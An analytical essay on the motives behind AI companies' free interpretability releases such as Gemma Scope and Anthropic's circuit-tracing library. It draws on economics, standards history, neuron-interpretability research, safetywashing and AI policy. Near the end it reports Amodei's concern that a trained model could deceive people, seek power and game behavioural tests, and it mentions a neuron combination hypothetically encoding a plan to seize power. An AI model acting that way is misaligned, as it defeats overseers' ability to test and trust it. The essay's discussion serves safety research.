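The effect grew with time and came mainly from newcomers. Work citing the mice also appeared in a wider range of journals and under more new keywords. The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), confirms that newcomers entered and tried more diverse lines of research. It adds that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which had been the main fear about openness.

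Citations are an imperfect measure here. Before the agreements, some academics used the mice without a licence and had reason not to disclose it, so part of the increase could be old use that had become safe to mention. Some researchers may also have switched from knock-out mice, which would lower the comparison group's citations and make the effect look bigger. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a rise that kept growing for years.

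The 2009 draft also contains a formula that fits a company's decision to release. Research proceeds in two stages, and each succeeds with probability p. If both succeed, the result is worth V. Each stage needs a researcher who earns w. Openness gives the second researcher an extra share ψ of the value, but it also raises A, the chance that a suitable second researcher turns up at all. The first stage is then worth

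$$\Pi_1 = pA(pV - \psi - w) - w$$

With p = 0.5, V = 100 and w = 5, the first stage is worth 1.75 if the first researcher keeps the idea fairly closed (ψ = 0, A = 0.3). Opening the idea raises the value to 5.5 if A rises to 0.6, even after giving away a share of ψ = 10. But if A rises only to 0.35, the value falls to about 1.1. Opening the idea is worthwhile when it brings in somebody who would not otherwise have come. A list of open problems takes little effort to write and raises A by showing a possible second researcher where to start.

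Like the mice, SAEs were expensive to make and became free to academics, and in both cases the evidence suggests that newcomers began using them. An independent researcher or a hackathon participant could not have trained Gemma Scope. Although the comparison fails in other respects, the mouse results make it likely that DeepMind's suites led to research that would not otherwise have happened.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to interpretability. Biologists already knew that the mice worked, and what they learn from a mouse often applies to people. Researchers still dispute whether SAEs work, and they may learn little about other models from a feature found in Gemma. The study also doesn't show what the owner gains, because Murray and colleagues measured the benefit to science and not to DuPont, which had resisted openness before giving in to pressure.

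Diversity, the study's main finding, can help or hinder a company. A firm can tell its employees what to work on, but academics work on its questions only if those questions appeal to them. If DeepMind wanted answers to its own 25 questions, much of what newcomers do won't help, but their exploration of other topics is their main advantage if it didn't know what to ask.

### A larger suite after the change of course

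In March 2025, DeepMind concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, yet in December it released Gemma Scope 2, its largest suite. Companies don't usually make their largest release in a field they have just decided to leave, so the team's own reasons matter for judging why DeepMind did.

Google released Gemma 3 itself in March 2025, so DeepMind probably did most of the work on the model's SAEs after the team had changed course. That makes it less likely that DeepMind was just releasing a finished project, which would have taken little effort. The design of the second suite also suggests that the work came later. In March, Smith and colleagues recommended that anyone who wants SAEs for a chat model take existing ones and train them further on a little chat data, and DeepMind made the suite's chat SAEs this way. They also singled out Matryoshka training as a recent hopeful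 sign, and the suite uses it. DeepMind may have promised the suite earlier and felt bound to finish it, but it was still spending money on it after its enthusiasm had faded.

For most artifacts, outsiders cannot tell whether the company made them for its own use and then gave them away. This case is more informative because the team announced that the value V of SAEs for its own research had fallen, while the cost C of the new suite was larger than before and most of it had not yet been spent. If the team went ahead anyway, the release rule implies that either V was higher than the word "deprioritised" suggests, or the gain from release, including any weight DeepMind puts on other people's benefit, was considerable.

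SAEs probably still had some value to the laboratory. The March post gives up on them as a breakthrough but predicts that they will be useful for exploring mysterious failures in a model, and a laboratory can keep using a tool after it stops improving it. But it could have got SAEs for its own debugging much more cheaply by training them on only a few layers of the model it was interested in.

DeepMind seems more likely to have been delegating applications of the suite than the research it no longer wanted to do. McDougall and colleagues hope that outsiders will use the suite to audit AI agents and to develop defences against jailbreaks, hallucination and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). Outsiders would then test many uses of an imperfect tool, and DeepMind would hear about the few that succeed. The team did also describe research on SAEs that it would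 like outsiders to do, such as working out why a known flaw happens, fixing it and checking that the fix worked. But it speculated that the field was already putting too much effort into SAEs, and if it believed this, encouraging more of the same research would be strange.

Gemma Scope 2 appears to be designed for people who already used the first suite. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* advises most people to start with SAEs of about 262,000 features and medium sparsity, and recommends the transcoders to people who want attribution graphs. It also notes that ARENA, a course in AI safety research, will switch its teaching material from the old suite to the new one. Gemma 2 was by then more than a year old, and the first suite had few SAEs for chat models, where refusals and jailbreaks occur, so researchers who had built projects on Gemma Scope would have wanted this upgrade.

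Service to users is the best explanation for the release, and delegating applications to outside researchers is a plausible second. But service explains DeepMind's actions better than it explains why they were worth the expense, and the study of users' experiments can't settle that question. Outside labour is unlikely to have been the whole motive, because DeepMind would then have been increasing its spending on that labour just after deciding that it was going into the wrong method.

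### Depending on a company's tools

The strongest complaint against such releases is that they determine what outsiders study, because most academics either avoid models without released tools or accept much poorer tools. Cywiński and colleagues built each of their secret-keeping models on an open model that already had public SAEs, which limited them to Gemma and Llama. Chopra writes that the quality and coverage of the available SAEs limit his analysis. The hackathon project's comparison with Gemma 4 required training a small SAE from scratch because DeepMind had not released any for that model.

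Outsiders also depend on what a company documents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the makers of Qwen's SAEs filtered out unusually large activations but did not specify the exact threshold, so anyone who wants to reproduce their measurements has to guess it.

The choice of method may matter more than the choice of model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested leading sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers already knew. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An SAE can thus rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. A student who learned interpretability from free SAEs might spend years on a technique that its best-equipped developer has moved on from. Free tools make this mistake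 easier, because a student can download a finished SAE for free but has to build most alternatives.

Some alternatives to SAEs need few resources, though. The linear probe that beat SAEs in DeepMind's test needs only an open model and some labelled examples. Outsiders have also had fair warning about SAEs, because DeepMind published detailed negative results within a year of releasing its first suite and repeated in the second announcement that it had deprioritised the research. Some outsiders use the free SAEs to study their flaws, which was among the open problems. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, for example, uses the standard public models, SAEs and labels because it aims to audit what practitioners use.

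Researchers can also use models other than Gemma. That study repeats its main analysis on a Llama model with a different suite, and the paper on massive activations covers three families of models. Such comparisons reduce the risk that the field mistakes Gemma's peculiarities for facts about language models in general. DeepMind's terms are also far lighter than DuPont's were. Users must credit DeepMind, but they don't have to report to it, ask its permission or give it a share of what they make.

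Developers that release SAE suites still decide which model gets the next one, and when. The surest way to weaken that control is to make SAEs cheaper to train. Smith and colleagues list this as a valuable project, and suggest that researchers might accept somewhat worse SAEs in exchange for a much lower initial cost. EleutherAI's training software for small budgets is a step toward this.

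## Setting standards and drawing users to a company's models

A company may benefit when outsiders depend on its tools. It sets a standard when other people adopt its formats and methods, which makes their work compatible with its own. It promotes a complement when a free tool increases demand for something else it owns, such as a model. A company can have either motive without the other, though people often conflate them.

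### What each motive requires

A standard forms when users gain from using what others use, and it lasts longer if switching is difficult. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher gains 4 units of benefit from using the same tool as her colleagues, because she can read their results and reuse their code, and would lose 3 in the effort of switching. A new tool must then be better by more than 7 before she switches alone. Once all her colleagues have switched, the new tool provides the gain of 4, and she would switch even if it were slightly worse than the old one. Users can therefore keep a standard for years despite better alternatives, then abandon it quickly.

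A company can benefit from a standard without selling anything related to it. Outsiders' improvements work with its own systems, its staff can use published results without converting them, and new employees already know the tools. By contrast, a tool released as a complement to the company's product helps only if it brings in people who would otherwise have used another company's product and the company earns something from them. Those people don't all have to use the same tool.

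### TensorFlow and PyTorch

Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch in early 2017. Both are free software libraries for building and training neural networks, and Foster lists them among the open resources that AI developers had long before the current wave of open models. Users gain a lot from choosing the same library as others, since most research code works with only one of them and switching means rewriting programs.

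Google could profit from TensorFlow by renting out computers, including some with chips of its own design that customers could at first use only through TensorFlow. Meta, which had no such business, gained from PyTorch because outsiders improved a library that its own engineers used every day, chip makers adapted their products to it, and new employees already knew how to use it.

Researchers moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch even though Google had a head start of more than a year and a stake in which library they used. TensorFlow originally required programmers to describe a whole computation before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to find. PyTorch ran each line immediately. Within about three years, PyTorch was the library named in most papers at the main machine-learning conferences that named one. Google changed TensorFlow in 2019 to run each line immediately by default, but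 researchers were already leaving, and many of Google's own later moved to JAX, another Google library. In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation with several corporate members. A company that gains mainly from everyone using the same tools loses little by giving up control of them, and its rivals may be more willing to adopt a tool it no longer controls.

In interpretability, DeepMind resembles Google in 2015 because it gives away tools for a model family that its parent company owns. Anthropic is closer to Meta because its library works on models that Anthropic doesn't own.

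| Release | Gain from using what others use | Cost of switching | What the owner can sell alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow (Google) | Large | High | Rented computers and chips |
| PyTorch (Meta) | Large | High | Nothing directly |
| Gemma Scope suites (DeepMind) | Moderate: shared features and descriptions | Low, since each new model needs a new suite | Google's cloud computing and Gemini, indirectly |
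| Circuit-tracing library (Anthropic) | Moderate: shared graph format | Low, since the format is public | Nothing that the library works on |

### What researchers have adopted

The closest thing to a standard is a file format for attribution graphs. When Neuronpedia began drawing these graphs in June 2025, Lin based the site's file requirements on Anthropic's data formats and added a checker that tells users which fields are missing. Researchers can upload graphs made with any software and from any model, as long as the file passes the check. The first examples included a Goodfire researcher's graph of GPT-2 and an EleutherAI researcher's graph of a small four-layer model. By then, about two weeks after Anthropic released its library, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site.

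Anthropic's original graphs show little about why the attention component moved information from one word to another. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, has since extended the method by adding attention to the graphs for a small Qwen model. Lin and colleagues built this extension into the same interface, with triangles for the new attention features and circles for the old kind. Hosts from Anthropic, DeepMind and Goodfire also teach the method together in a two-part video course on making and analysing the graphs, which Lin lists among the products of the five organisations' collaboration in August 2025.

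Adopting the method has not locked anyone in. Meta's researchers trained a type of transcoder that Anthropic's library could not read, but they did not have to convert their transcoders because Michael Hanna helped extend the library. A company that wanted to control a standard would have little reason to welcome such an extension.

The evidence on Gemma is harder to interpret. In June 2025, Neuronpedia could draw new graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, because DeepMind had already trained transcoders for it. By August, the site also offered Qwen3 4B, using transcoders that Anthropic's fellows had trained. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, of which 18 were Gemma models, 12 were Qwen models, 3 were Llama models and none was Anthropic's. These counts don't show how much people use each model. The list consists of models for which somebody has supplied tools or data, and DeepMind supplied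 them for ten versions of Gemma 3 at once.

Outside researchers also build tools for models without the developer's help. The site hosts SAEs that Goodfire, EleutherAI and OpenMOSS trained for Meta's Llama models. David Chanin, an independent contributor, trained SAEs for Gemma 4, for which DeepMind had released none, but he also trained them for Qwen and the Allen Institute's Olmo. If popular models get tools anyway, a developer that pays for a suite gets tools sooner and with better coverage, but can't credit the suite with all the research that follows.

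A course could have a more lasting effect than a list, because students tend to keep using the tools they learned with. If ARENA has made the switch to Gemma Scope 2 that DeepMind announced, each new class will start on Gemma. But a student who can load one SAE can learn to load another in an afternoon, and course organisers can change the model in next year's exercises.

### Who earns anything

Decode Research, the organisation at the centre of this activity, earns very little from it. It runs Neuronpedia as a project of Ashgro, a charity that handles its money, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). The site doesn't charge researchers, even those who need unusually heavy access. Its donation page, *Decode*, offers free code and data under a licence that allows almost any use, and lists "standardized types/APIs" among the benefits. Its supporters include several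 philanthropic funds and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said on the funding site Manifund that he had suggested one of Decode's applications, for computing power to generate pages describing features, and expected to pay for part of it (*Decode research compute for generating dashboards*).

Nobody could easily start charging for Neuronpedia, either. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), Lin writes that the team paused most other development for about two months to prepare the code for release. Anyone can now run a private copy, load the public data into it, or replace one part and keep the rest. If Decode raised its prices or favoured one laboratory's models, a dissatisfied group could set up a competing site within days. This protects users and prevents the companies that support the shared host from using it to lock them in.

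Gemma is free to download, so Google could earn money from Gemma Scope only indirectly. As a hypothetical example, suppose the suites bring Gemma 2,000 researchers who would otherwise have used another model, and each spends $1,000 a year on rented computers. If a quarter of that goes to Google and Google keeps 30 percent of it as profit, Google makes $150,000 a year, which would hardly pay for one senior researcher. The profit would still be small for Google if the real numbers were several times larger. Academics use the small Gemma models because they can run them on their own machines instead of renting.

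Business customers could matter more. If one company chose Gemma for a product because it could inspect the model, and then spent $10 million a year on Google's cloud, it would bring in 20 times as much profit on the same assumptions. But DeepMind has addressed its releases to safety and interpretability researchers and doesn't try to persuade businesses in its announcements. Alibaba fits the complement motive better because it runs a cloud business and its Qwen team presented Qwen-Scope partly as a way for developers to fix faults in products built on Qwen.

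The complement motive doesn't fit Anthropic, at least for its tools. Anthropic has no open-weight models, and a researcher who gets better at tracing Gemma has no new reason to pay for Claude. The closest thing to an exception is that outsiders use Claude to build interpretability software. Lin had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, make a small application out of Neuronpedia's parts from a single prompt. But the instructions for one community project suggest using either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and the revenue from such use must be trivial.

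Anthropic gains from the standard, much as Meta gained from PyTorch. When DeepMind, Goodfire and EleutherAI test transcoder designs and report the results in terms Anthropic's researchers use, Anthropic can apply them to Claude with little translation. This benefit depended on working out the method before others did, not on owning a model family. The library cost little to make, so even a small gain could justify it.

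### Reading neurons without SAEs

Nearly everything in the DeepMind suites is built on the assumption that researchers can't understand individual neurons directly and need a second network to interpret them. Astral Codex Ten described researchers giving up hope of a single correct technique by 2025. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most neurons directly. He also argued that the early evidence against this had been misread, and that he had helped spread the misreading.

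That evidence included a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that seems to have several unrelated meanings polysemantic. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

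Cammarata calls the pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role grows from one idea into related ones. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, without making it larger or changing its data. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret before, but 99 to 100 percent were afterward.

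For language models, the essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. For example, a "Titanic" neuron activates strongly for the ship and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

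Goodfire followed with a more technical study of a different Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of certain neuron activations to zero and found that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the description to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Replacing neurons with simulations based on the descriptions undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neurons.

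These are good results, but the tests are fairly lenient. One of the neurons they studied responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would probably distinguish the texts that usually activate the neuron from random ones, but it would miss the tornadoes. Similarly, a small average rise in error could hide a large effect on rare behaviour, which safety researchers care a great deal about.

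Neel Nanda, whose team built the Gemma suites, said the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thought Cammarata had defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples looked polysemantic to him. Nanda also told the Hindustan Times that even a good account of one neuron can leave out what it does in combination with others. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to seize power when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

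Some of the excitement came from many readers misleadingly comparing the new 90 percent with a 2023 result from Cammarata's project at OpenAI, which had judged only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Thezvi, a blog on AI, points out that the two figures don't measure the same thing, because they come from different models, tools and definitions. In a fairer comparison, which uses GPT-2 XL both times, Cammarata now finds that about 70 percent of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

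### Support from outside Goodfire

Evidence for neurons also comes from outside Goodfire. Nine months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced computations through ordinary neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. When a model had to work out which state a city is in before naming that state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded that intermediate step, and changing them changed the answer. They point out that their method requires no additional training.

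Two researchers from Anthropic's own programme found a weakness in the suites. Mateusz Piotrowski, who helped to write the circuit-tracing library, and Stepan Shabalin, an Anthropic fellow, examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of the same neuron.

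Features that match a neuron in the model make up 57.9 percent of feature activations in the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 82.8 percent in the 27-billion-parameter one. Much of what users see in DeepMind's most compute-intensive transcoders therefore duplicates what the model already contained. The other features tended to change when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start, so they may reflect the transcoder's training more than how the model works.

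The researchers also compared two ways of building a stand-in for the original model. One kept only the strongest neuron activations, about 50 per token, and corrected the result with a small trained adjustment. The other used transcoders. The neuron-based models made predictions closer to the original's, although the transcoders reproduced its internal values more accurately. This suggests that some of what transcoders capture has little effect on what the model does.

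Transcoders still had advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when researchers considered only strong activations, but harder when they included weaker ones. DeepMind's transcoders also gave more complete attribution graphs than neurons did at the sizes people normally use. A researcher studying fine distinctions or early layers would have good reason to download Gemma Scope 2.

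### What a new method does to the value of a standard

If researchers shifted to studying neurons, the most expensive releases would lose the most value. Every open-weight model comes with its neurons, so a developer that had spent nothing on interpretability could offer researchers much the same starting point as one that had trained tools totaling a trillion parameters. The suites would no longer be a reason to choose Gemma. Goodfire did its language-model studies mainly on Qwen and reports similar results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with trillions of parameters. Training a full suite of SAEs for a model that size would be extremely expensive. Other researchers have quickly taken up the approach. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) cites Cammarata's essay as motivation for studying neurons and their circuits directly.

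The cheaper releases would remain more useful if researchers went back to neurons. Attribution graphs can be built from neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did by treating neurons as the features. Nanda's objection about combinations is also a reason to keep using graphs, since they show which neurons act together. Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's code and data, and has since hosted SAEs, transcoders, natural language autoencoders and several other kinds of tool. It would need few changes to focus on neurons again, and it already has pages for OpenAI's sparse model that show a neuron's positive and negative activations side by side.

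Switching tools is also getting easier, whichever method becomes standard. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building an interpretability tool often takes a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt. In the earlier example, if an AI agent cuts the researcher's effort of changing tools from 3 to 0.5, a rival has to be better by 4.5, instead of 7, for her to switch alone. Shared formats then matter mostly because colleagues use them, and colleagues can switch together.

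Neuron descriptions could become the next standard. Neurons are already part of a model, but someone has to work out what each one does, and a large model has millions. Goodfire has put an atlas of neurons online, and if other researchers come to rely on its descriptions, it could become the standard source for them, as DeepMind has been for SAEs. Goodfire would have a stronger commercial motive than DeepMind did, because it sells interpretability tools to businesses (Anthropic is among its investors, according to Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A*). But descriptions are short texts that a better model can rewrite next year, so they would give Goodfire even less hold on users than a suite of SAEs would.

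## Public reputation, regulators and sincere concern for safety

The public and most officials will never work with interpretability tools, as job applicants, outside researchers and developers who use Gemma do. But they may hear that a company has given safety researchers a large set of free tools and conclude that the company is careful. A company that wanted this reaction would publish much the same files, with much the same announcement, as one that only wanted AI to be safer.

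### When a release can show that a developer is careful

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action can reveal something that an observer cannot see. His example was education. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can see a degree. If studying is easier for able people, a degree may be worth the trouble to them and to nobody else, and the employer can rely on it even if the courses taught nothing useful. Economists call such an action a costly signal. For AI developers, it works if B, the value of being thought careful, lies between what the action costs a careful developer and what it costs a careless one:

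$$c_{\text{careful}} < B < c_{\text{careless}}$$

An expensive release does not by itself show that a developer is careful. If a suite costs every developer 8 and the benefit B is 10, careful and careless developers both release one, so the audience can't tell them apart. If it costs every developer 12, neither kind releases one, and the audience still can't tell them apart.

The suites also took little computing power compared with the training of large models, so a developer with a frontier budget could produce them even if it cared little about safety. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that affects the whole market, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, and Gemma Scope took a little over a fifth of that, or about 0.6 percent of the Act's threshold. Gemma Scope 2 needed five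 times as much storage as Gemma Scope, and if it also needed five times as much computing power, its share would be about 3 percent.

Both kinds of developer pay the same for computing power, but a careless developer can expect more damage from letting outsiders look inside its models, because it has more to hide. The table uses invented numbers, with B at 10 and the cost of making and publishing a suite at 3.

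| Tools released for | Expected damage, careful developer | Expected damage, careless developer | Total costs | Who releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 and 4 | Both |
| The company's main product | 2 | 12 | 5 and 15 | Only the careful one |

The actual releases resemble the first row. DeepMind's suites cover Gemma but not Gemini. Anthropic's library runs on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, so anything embarrassing that a user finds with it would reflect on a competitor. Alibaba released a similar kind of suite to DeepMind's but presented it largely as an aid to product development, so a reader could not tell from the files alone which company was more worried about safety.

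Releasing a suite of interpretability tools may be some evidence that a developer cares about safety, because a careless developer might not employ anyone able to build one. But the evidence comes from employing the team, which the company has to pay every year, and a published paper would provide nearly as much of it.

The public mostly notices demonstrations. In 2024 Anthropic let people talk for a day to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations because researchers had amplified its feature for the bridge. DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 opens with a picture of a Gemma model answering as a pirate after someone activated its pirate features. Neither demonstration required releasing a trillion parameters of tools for download. A company that wants recognition for the tools themselves depends on other people to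 mention it. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, told Linåker and colleagues that companies contribute to open-source projects hoping that the next release will mention their name.

### The charge of safetywashing

Critics use the word safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing, for presenting something as a contribution to safety in order to look responsible. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues gave it a narrower meaning in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that many of these scores rose with general ability and training compute. A company could use such benchmarks to pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

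Interpretability is open to the narrower charge because the same work can serve either purpose. Anthropic and Alibaba, for example, gave different accounts of fixing nearly the same language-switching fault, and neither account is false.

The best evidence for the broader charge is DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2, which the company filed under "Responsibility & Safety". In it, DeepMind's interpretability team writes that the tools let researchers see what models are "thinking about" and can help trace risks across a model's entire "brain". The team doesn't mention there that it had deprioritised basic research on the main technique, though it told other researchers so in a separate post. To support the case for covering large models, the team cites C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that helped find a possible route to a cancer therapy, but says it did not train the tools on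 that model. The team also calls this coverage crucial for safety problems that arise only in larger, modern models, but 27 billion parameters is small compared with the models that companies sell.

The announcement is therefore more positive than the research. But full safetywashing would also require that the release did little for safety or that DeepMind concealed the tools' limits, and the evidence for either is weaker. Outsiders have used the first suite for several studies, including one on models that keep secrets. DeepMind also published its discouraging test of SAEs nine months before the announcement, in enough detail for critics to cite it as evidence that the company was promoting a technique it had lost faith in.

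The suites would also be an odd choice for a company interested only in appearances. Few people outside the field know what a sparse autoencoder is, and a short video would impress them more for far less money. The Golden Gate demonstration probably did more for Anthropic's public image than the circuit-tracing library, although nobody has measured either effect.

Even an honest release could lead people to trust a company too much, if they assume that its models must be safe because it can look inside them. In a VentureBeat article on Anthropic's research, the researcher Sayash Kapoor calls interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour and says it matters most alongside filters, verifiers and human-centred design. The risk is greater when the tools apply to one model and the customer uses another, as with Gemma and Gemini.

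### What laws and policies reward

A company might hope that releases will earn it lighter treatment from regulators. That would require some way for releases to affect regulators' decisions, such as a rule favouring companies that make them or an official with discretion who takes them into account.

Europe has the most detailed rules. According to the European Commission, developers of the most capable models can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice. Google and Anthropic both signed the code in 2025. The chapter's ten commitments, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), don't require developers to release interpretability tools or give them credit for doing so.

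Some provisions come close. The signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but as a principle in the preamble, not a duty. One example of a safety measure is offering tools that others can use to reduce the risks "stemming from the model", meaning the powerful model that the developer has to assess. A suite for Gemma does not reduce risks from Gemini, so it would not count towards Google's duties for Gemini. Tools for Gemini would count, as would tools for Claude in Anthropic's case, but the companies keep these private.

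Released tools could help signatories in two smaller ways. Signatories must make their model evaluations reproducible, and using publicly available tools is one way to show this. Their evaluators must also be qualified, and one accepted qualification is having developed a published method that is widely used or peer-reviewed. But a PhD or three years of relevant work also qualifies, so this requirement gives developers little reason to train a suite of SAEs.

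The code also gives companies an alternative to public release. It calls for evaluation teams, including independent outside ones, to have adequate access to a model, including its activations where appropriate. A developer could satisfy the regulator by letting a few evaluators inspect its main model under a confidentiality agreement, without releasing anything to the public. This may do more for safety than a public suite for a smaller model, because the evaluators would be examining the system people use.

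The phrase "state of the art" creates a less obvious incentive to publish. Signatories accept that they will often have to use methods at least that advanced. If a company published an interpretability method and regulators came to regard it as the state of the art, its rivals would have to adopt something as good, and the company would have a head start. Publishing the tools as well would make compliance cheaper for the rivals, so the company might publish the method but keep the tools. There is no sign that any company has tried this. As long as a simple probe can beat SAEs at spotting harmful requests, no regulator could reasonably require SAEs.

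ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, expects companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to face fewer audits and less friction with regulators. Its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts that companies that don't sign will have to prove compliance in other ways, with more paperwork. A company would get these benefits by signing the code, whether or not it has released a tool.

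The EU AI Act's documentation duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Qwen 3, which uses the Apache licence, is a natural candidate for this exemption, while Google's own terms for Gemma 3 would probably make it harder to claim. The exemption gives companies a reason to release models openly, but not to build interpretability tools for them.

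American policy gives companies even less reason to release tools. The federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* mainly directs government agencies. It proposes an interpretability research programme under DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and encourages open models. Both could bring money and attention to the field, but neither gives a company credit for publishing tools. Bau, McGrath and two colleagues had argued to the government in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025) that American developers were holding the country back by blocking the access that interpretability requires. They pointed to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared system that lets researchers examine the computations of large models securely. Releasing free tools for models that are already open does not address their complaint.

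California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, to tell the state about serious incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. A developer can meet all of these duties without releasing any interpretability tools.

The newest commitment is the accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. An interpretability team could help with the monitoring, but it would do so inside the company. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards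 and best practices, though Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have not adopted a common testing method. A company whose tools everyone already used might have more influence at those meetings, but it is too early to know. Every release discussed here came before the accord.

Spence's theory also explains why the public can learn little from the accord itself. Its terms come down to companies policing themselves (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all signed, and signing was no harder for a careless company than for a careful one. The signatories themselves say it may make sense to turn the steps into law later (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). If the government did so, a company that had ignored the steps would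 face consequences, and the public could start to learn something from the pledge.

So none of these policies directly rewards the releases that companies have made. Releases could still earn goodwill informally. An official who has seen researchers use a company's tools may take its staff more seriously, and companies can remind officials of their releases in private. A company that wants credit has to ask for it, so written evidence of this motive would most likely appear in consultation responses and safety frameworks. The timing suggests that goodwill with regulators was not the main reason for at least Gemma Scope, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, just before the AI Act came into force and about a year before the code of practice was finished.

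### Amodei on the urgency of interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for concern in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He starts from the fact that nobody designs a language model's internal workings. Developers set the training conditions and the workings emerge, much as a gardener sets the conditions for a plant but not its exact shape.

His most important example is deception. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and behavioural tests are an unreliable way to find out because a deceptive model would try to pass them. He compares this to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. He thinks the debate about this danger has become so polarised because researchers can't look inside a model to confirm or rule out deception. Interpretability could provide evidence for both sides.

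Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that could find most of a model's problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

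This argument gives people who sincerely care about safety a strong reason to release tools. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence in which every advance helps somewhat, so a discovery at a university is nearly as good as one at Anthropic. He urges academics to join because they can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources. That is much easier when somebody else has already trained the tools, as DeepMind did for its suites. Amodei's main argument doesn't mention releasing tools, but Anthropic cited his essay when it released its circuit-tracing library the following month.

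Amodei also states a commercial aim. He encourages Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and, as a further incentive, warns them that Anthropic will try to use it to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. American lenders, for example, must be able to explain why they refused a mortgage, and he says that the opacity of AI models is a legal obstacle to using them for such decisions.

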